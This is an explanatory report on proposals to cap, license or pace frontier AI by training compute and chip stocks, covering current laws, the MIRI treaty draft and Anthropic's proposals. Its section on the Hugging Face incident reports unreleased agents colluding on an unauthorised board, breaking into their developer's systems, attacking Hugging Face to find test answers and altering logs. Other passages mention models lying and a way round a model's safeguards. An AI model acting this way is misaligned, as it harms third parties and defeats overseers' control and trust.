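# Central Limits on AI: Capping, Licensing or Allocating Frontier Compute and the Number of Systems

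## What a limit on AI would count, and the forms it can take

Central limits on AI are rules by which a national government or an international body would restrict the most capable AI systems by quantity. They could limit how much computing power ("compute") goes into these systems, how fast that compute grows, who may use it, or how many systems exist. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and most of them regulate compute. Compute attracts regulators because it depends on physical chips, which can be counted. A handful of companies design these specialised chips, and one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all of them.

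By December 2026, heads of leading AI companies were calling for limits, but the word can mean very different measures. A ban on training above a certain size and a yearly quota of new chips both restrict compute, but they count different things and would bind different companies.

### Training, inference and the units

A frontier system is built around a model, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters). Developers start from random weights and run text through the model. For each fragment of text, or token, the model predicts what comes next, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to be useful. The whole computation that produces a model is called a training run. Developers then usually do post-training,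 which means training the existing model further on examples of good answers or by rewarding successful attempts at tasks such as programming. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the initial training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

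where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of tokens. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference involves only the first part, about 2N operations per token, but it goes on for as long as people use the model.

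FLOP/s is the number of operations that hardware performs per second. It is easy to confuse with FLOP, a total count of operations, but a limit on one does not limit the other. Suppose that each of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, around 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. Together they would complete 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, while a million such chips would take about seven hours.

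Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips, which matters for some of the limits below.

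### The quantities an authority could limit

Existing AI laws mostly count the operations used in each training run. A ceiling on that number limits the size of each run but not how many runs a company carries out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. A per-run ceiling would therefore apply to the largest runs but miss much of the work that leads up to them.

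An authority could instead limit the stock of chips, which bounds the total computing that can be done at any one time, or the yearly growth of that stock. Either way, it has to choose a unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the number of Google TPUs shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. A quota on the number of chips would have missed part of that growth, which a quota in H100-equivalents would have captured.

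Electrical power is harder to hide than chips and easier to meter, but a fixed limit on power allows more computing as hardware becomes more efficient. OpenAI reported that its computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, so it roughly tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled over the same year. A limit would also have to specify whether it counts the rated power of the chips or the power drawn by the whole data centre, which is about twice as much.

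Other limits would count organisations or systems. The number of frontier developers is small under any definition, and Epoch AI tracks five as the leading users of compute. There are many more models, and their number depends on the cut-off. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts those that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and assigns each to the country of its main developer. An authority that limited models would also have to decide whether a post-trained variant of an existing model counts as a new one.

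The number of running copies is separate from the number of models. A developer can load the same weights onto as many chips as it can obtain, so one permitted model may run as a vast number of simultaneous copies. Inference capacity limits the number of copies, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. But a limit on chips only loosely limits copies. Epoch AI calculated that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The growth rates differed because running agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would not account for this difference.

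### The instruments

Having chosen what to count, an authority can do several things with the number.

- A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell a regulator that it has trained, or plans to train, a model above a certain size. The developer may proceed.
- A licence is permission that an actor must hold beforehand. A company planning a very large run might have to submit a safety case and wait for an answer.
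- A cap is a maximum that nobody may exceed, for example a rule that no training run anywhere may use more than a stated number of operations.
- An allocation divides a limited quantity. If the world agreed to add ten million H100-equivalents next year, a treaty might assign four million to one country and three million to another.
- A permit is a tradable right to part of a capped quantity. A company holding permits for 10^26 FLOP that needs only half could sell the rest.
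- A tax puts a price on each unit, say on every hour of use of an H100-equivalent, and leaves the total to the market.

Permits and taxes are closely related, but with permits the authority fixes the quantity and lets the price vary, while with a tax it fixes the price and lets the quantity vary.

Published plans for international agreements mostly combine several of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such plans. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four require an authority's approval before training, and only two cap chip production. Monitoring is therefore common even among plans that differ on what it should lead to.

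Much of the public argument is about the compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a duty or prohibition applies. The threshold alone determines very little, because its effect depends on which rule applies above it. GPT-4, for example, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the threshold had been 10^25 FLOP, a reporting rule would have required OpenAI to file a notice, a licensing rule would have required it to wait for approval, and a ban would have made GPT-4 illegal.

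One form of limit can also turn into another over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favours a progression in which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as is already required for rocket launches. The numerical threshold could stay the same throughout.

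Proposals also differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects thresholds for extra scrutiny to rise, so that they keep covering only the few largest systems. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are concerned with agreements to prevent catastrophe, point out that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall as methods improve. The threshold for a prohibition meant to block those capabilities would then have to fall too. Someone who supports "a threshold at 10^25" may have either change in mind.

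### Who holds the compute now

By the end of 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two thirds of the computing capacity. The total in H100-equivalents is also near 20 million, because slower and faster chips roughly balance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts that total at 17.1 million. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates for individual chips, most of which have ranges that span a factor of about two. Epoch's count excludes smaller designers and includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on.

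The stock tripled in 2025. If it grew another 2.6-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest annual figure for computing capacity, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At that rate, the stock would become several times larger while an authority spent two years negotiating a limit on it.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google alone held about a quarter. The physical sites are also few. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a November 2026 count of 96 large data centres with a total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents. The two biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, account for 2.1 million of these.

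Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers, while Google and Meta own large fleets and give their frontier laboratories only a part. The estimates for use at the end of 2025 are these:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
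| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's stock. A limit that applied only to these five would leave most AI compute unrestricted, at least until someone else gathered enough to train a rival model. It would affect products as well as research, because OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for customer inference.

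The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Estimates for China are rough because of smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 by two separate methods, but it presents only the order of magnitude as reliable. Rented compute also complicates any national allocation, because a chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese laboratory uses could count against any of the three countries.

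The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend would put the largest runs of late 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, though developers seldom publish the real figures.

### Thresholds in current law

The European Union has the lowest of the prominent thresholds. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model should not be classified this way. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to train such models, but they must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report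 serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including post-training. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

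Grok 4's training compute is about fifty times the European threshold and five times the American ones, but all three laws allow models of that size. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to place a general cap on the compute of a training run.

The United States does tie a licence to a quantity of hardware. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule does not mention training runs, but it affects them, because 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier.

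## The case for a fixed worldwide ceiling on training

Under the laws described above, a company may train a model of any size if it fulfills duties such as reporting and testing. The strictest proposals would instead forbid training anywhere in the world above a fixed number of operations, for years or decades. Their supporters want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they believe nobody yet knows how to control it.

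The most detailed of these plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the articles of a treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

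### Why stop, and why everywhere

Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues take today's failures as a warning. Users can still phrase requests so that models produce answers their developers tried to block, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Developers can correct such faults while they can still switch the model off, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might prevent them from doing either. It could kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

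The argument does not depend on certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

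A ceiling on training compute is less direct than a ban on dangerous abilities, but developers can calculate a run's operations in advance, whereas they find out what a model can do only after training it. The difficulty is choosing the number, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why existing forecasts do not supply one. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to estimate how much better a larger run will make a model at predicting text, but nobody has a reliable way to turn that estimate into the amount of compute at which a model could, say, do AI research unaided. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. The paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake immediately.

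Scher and colleagues want the ceiling to apply worldwide because a halt by one country would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They also want to stop training before a dangerous model exists. Once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, an authority has to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive supervision.

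Some AI companies hope that AI will soon do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so that a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may already be dangerous. People would also need to trust these systems, or at least be able to get useful work from them safely, before alignment was solved. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement that can last for decades, even if governments later decide that a shorter halt is enough.

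### The draft agreement, step by step

A developer's obligations under the MIRI draft would depend on the size of the planned training run. A developer could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. The team chose that threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The developer would need permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its government would first send the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, which would let inspectors check that nobody was using newly invented techniques. During training, the technical body could request copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

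The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size cost around a million dollars in late 2025, so the ban would affect many companies besides the largest laboratories.

Models from before the agreement would remain legal, including those that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers could continue to modify them, but only with post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts any further training of these models as post-training. Without this rule, a company could continue an old model's original training up to the higher limit.

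A separate rule would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the monitoring.

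The cluster rule supports the training limits by making large runs very slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If chips achieve half of that in practice, 16 of them need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster of 10,000 needs a little over two days.

| Limit in the draft | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 14 days | 33 minutes |
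| 10^23 FLOP (ban on post-training) | 145 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on training) | 4 years | 2.3 days |

MIRI gives 730 days for this case, half the four years given here. That would be consistent with training at 8-bit precision, which runs about twice as fast on an H100. At either speed, the cluster rule makes the main ban much harder to break than the other two limits. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could exceed the post-training limit in under five months.

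MIRI's team concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s, and someone with a hidden cluster of that size could break the main ban in about three days.

The draft also restricts research. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so Scher and colleagues think that a limit on hardware alone would fail. They also worry about sudden jumps, because the transformer, the design behind current language models, is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The restrictions would cover work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, but not specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to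 do the restricted work. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that the two together could persuade nearly all other countries to join. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If any country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

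### Why the ceiling is below models already in use

The MIRI ceiling is about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. It is also below the compute used for two smaller training runs of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The ceiling is this low even though MIRI's team did not think that the leading models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense.

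Part of the explanation is that the team assumed an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that the compute needed for a given ability was falling at least threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would produce a model as capable as one that took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing.

The team also thought that leading models might be close to having dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were signs that AI was speeding up AI research. The dangerous level was probably higher than the existing frontier, but nobody knew by how much. The team therefore wanted new models to stay below the frontier as a margin of safety. It recognised that larger runs are easier to detect, which favours a higher ceiling,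 but gave this point little weight.

Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft is less strict in this respect because it would leave existing models in service.

That exemption covers every model trained before the agreement takes effect, so each year of delay exempts more capable models. By December 2026 these would include systems well beyond those the team had judged safe enough. The more capable the exempt models are, the more likely it is that a ceiling on training would also need controls on inference.

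Models trained below the ceiling could also gain ability by working longer on each problem, which weakens the ceiling but does not cancel it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for a MIRI fellowship, examined how far this can replace training. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,000. The gains also levelled off as the models used more tokens.

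### Why other ceilings are up to a thousand times higher

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three other plans from 2025 that contain a numerical ban: one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Plan | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Approval or licence from (FLOP) | Maximum speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
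| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The bans differ so widely partly because the plans rely on regulators to different degrees. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans require developers to get a licence from 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator can refuse runs far smaller than those the plans ban. Scher and colleagues doubt that any regulator could tell which large runs are safe, since nobody knows how to align advanced AI, so they ban the whole range that the other two plans leave to a regulator's judgement.

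The speed limits also make the higher ceilings stricter than they look. A run would need just over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed, and 116 days at Aguirre's.

The plans also reflect different views of existing models. When Miotti and Aguirre published in 2025, 10^27 FLOP was above every training run on public record, so their bans would have stopped further growth without putting new models below the frontier. But if the largest runs of late 2026 are near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, as the growth trend suggests, all four plans would now forbid them.

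### The "hardwired pause"

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper proposing to build the limit into chips. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the idea in the newspaper Mint. Governments would stop the production of chips capable of training frontier models. Manufacturers could still make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The authors think the resulting pause in training could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

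Inference-only chips are possible because only training requires a chip to calculate corrections and change the weights. Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a chip restricts the operations needed for training. Its makers could also design it to run only models that had passed safety standards. In one version, the manufacturer builds an approved model's weights permanently into the circuits. Chips of this kind already exist. Few customers want hardware that becomes obsolete with the next model, but a long pause would remove that drawback.

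Existing chips are harder to deal with. Governments would first have to find and register the great majority of them and verify that their owners were not using them for training. The old chips would go out of service as inference-only chips became available. Fithian argues that cheating on the necessary scale would be difficult, because OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Researchers could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent work. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is complying.

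The hardwired pause addresses a weakness that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan, which would leave the world's AI chips in place so that people could keep using existing models. A country that broke the agreement could then start a large training run before others had time to respond. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues kept the chips as a compromise between safety and political feasibility. Inference-only chips might let people keep using AI while denying a violator the hardware for training.

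It is uncertain whether engineers can make such chips soon enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility as medium and estimated that the work would take one to four years. It also warned that owners could probably convert some of today's inference chips to training easily, so new chips would have to be designed to be bad at training. Until those chips replaced existing ones, the pause would depend on inspectors watching ordinary chips, as the MIRI plan does.

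Stopping production may be the easier part. Few companies make the most advanced chips and machines, which is why *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a halt as simple. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if production spread to more places, which is a reason to act soon.

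### The cost to harmless work

A ceiling on operations applies regardless of what a model is for, so a company training a large model for drug discovery would face the same limit as one trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. MIRI also acknowledges that a ceiling set too low would lose a huge amount of value.

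They reply mainly by pointing to exemptions. The technical body could authorise activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including training runs above 10^24 FLOP if it supervised them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a moratorium in which specialised systems for biology and medicine would continue, and more kinds of work would be permitted as scientists came to understand AI better. The technical body could also propose changes to the thresholds.

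These provisions would help developers whose work has a narrow and recognisable purpose. They offer less to someone who wants a better general-purpose model, because the agreement is meant to hold back general ability. Whether that restriction is worthwhile depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who agrees with Scher and colleagues that the risk of extinction may be 10% can regard the delay in benefits as worth accepting, while someone who thinks the next generation of models is almost certainly safe would see the agreement as giving up a lot for little in return.

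The thresholds would also be easier to tighten than to relax. The head of the technical body could change them immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would create a security risk, which is more often a reason to lower a limit than to raise it. Any lasting change would need the approval of the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could block it. The same veto would apply to exemptions, so a hospital in Brazil could train a large medical model under an exemption only if neither government vetoed it.

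## The case for licences and speed limits tied to safety

MIRI's ceiling would apply whatever a developer could show about a model's safety. Other people who fear losing control of AI want development to continue in stages. Developers would have to show at each stage that their safeguards were good enough, and a public authority could refuse to let them continue. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both support some version of this, but they disagree on how much governments should decide.

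### From licences to mandatory testing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a few months earlier, argued that stopping AI forever was neither possible nor desirable, but that a slow transition would give institutions time to adapt and put rules in place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also testified in 2023 and asked for a "testing and auditing regime", as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts.

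Congress did not adopt licensing, but in 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill focused on testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violators would face steep daily fines. Because the testing requirement applies before release, the bill is closer to licensing the sale of models than their training.

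Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have taken a lot of effort and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had hit this problem several times with its own voluntary safety policy.

By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how seriously frontier models could threaten cybersecurity. He compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

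### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 took, would be exempt if it earned $100 million and spent $400 million a year.

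The financial test keeps a fairly low compute threshold from catching small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. A system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, so a rule based on training compute may soon be out of date. Anthropic concedes part of this point and expects that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

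Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would publish the results and issue a report on their overall level of risk at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would then examine its most capable models, read the unredacted report and publish a review of it.

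A government agency could intervene if the developer had not done the required assessments, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also intervene if the developer or the evaluator found that a model in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency might fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use.

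Anthropic offers these powers as options for lawmakers, along with several ways to restrain them. One is to make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another is to forbid it to act on its own judgement of the risk. With that restriction, the agency could not block a model it thought dangerous if a qualified evaluator had examined the model properly and both the evaluator and the developer had found the risk acceptable. None of the remedies would stop a developer from training a model.

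The US government showed the same month that it could already take models off the market, when it used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for at least a week. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #173* that officials objected to a way around Fable's safeguards, which turned out to be asking the model to fix a piece of code. Two other models could easily find the same weaknesses in the code. If his account is right, the government withdrew one company's products over an ability that its competitors' products shared. Anthropic's framework would guard against this by requiring that equally capable models be held to the same standards.

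### The attack on Hugging Face

A rule that applies at release cannot prevent harm from models that a company is still testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was running unreleased models as agents on ExploitGym, its internal test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. The agents began to communicate with one another, broke into OpenAI's own systems and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

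OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR (2026) published their report, which mainly covers 7 to 13 July, on 26 August. The attack was much larger than people had thought. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. Some agents tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

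The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It alarmed people because no human directed it and so many agents worked together against the controls meant to contain them. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the attack as a shock that changed what researchers and executives thought safety required. By the end of August OpenAI had slowed frontier development to strengthen its safeguards, and in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

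### Pacing the frontier

Staff of AI companies petitioned for pacing in July. In September Amodei (2026), the head of a leading company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not want training or technical progress to stop.

He gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR later measured this inside Anthropic and found, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than replace them. Anthropic redacted most of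 the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the estimate.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is based on one large incident and several smaller ones, but the same behaviour would do more harm if the agents were more capable, even if their goals were no worse.

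Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and so gave researchers little to study. Current models do both, and researchers can study them to learn what goes wrong in training and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

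His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
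3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman announced that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, but the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. The Accord is not binding, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

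### A waiting period between models

The next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The first three build on the June framework but apply earlier in development. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and the government could block training and internal use if the risk was unacceptable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that federal law would set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. Companies that followed the rules would still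 be liable for harm they caused through negligence.

Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment and security work. Researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

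How much the wait would slow progress depends on how fast development would otherwise go. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows about six successive models a year and a 90-day wait about four, however quickly the models work. If a company needs six months to build each model, it would lose only part of the newest model's help by waiting. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the wait would become the main constraint. Amodei likens it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running out of control.

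Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which would allow the same chain about 26 models a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei believes even this wait stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that Anthropic may extend it. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

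Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed legal wait is also too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right about the initial waiting period, which would allow four to six generations a year. With each generation helping to build the next, progress could still be very fast. The agency would decide whether to tighten the limit later.

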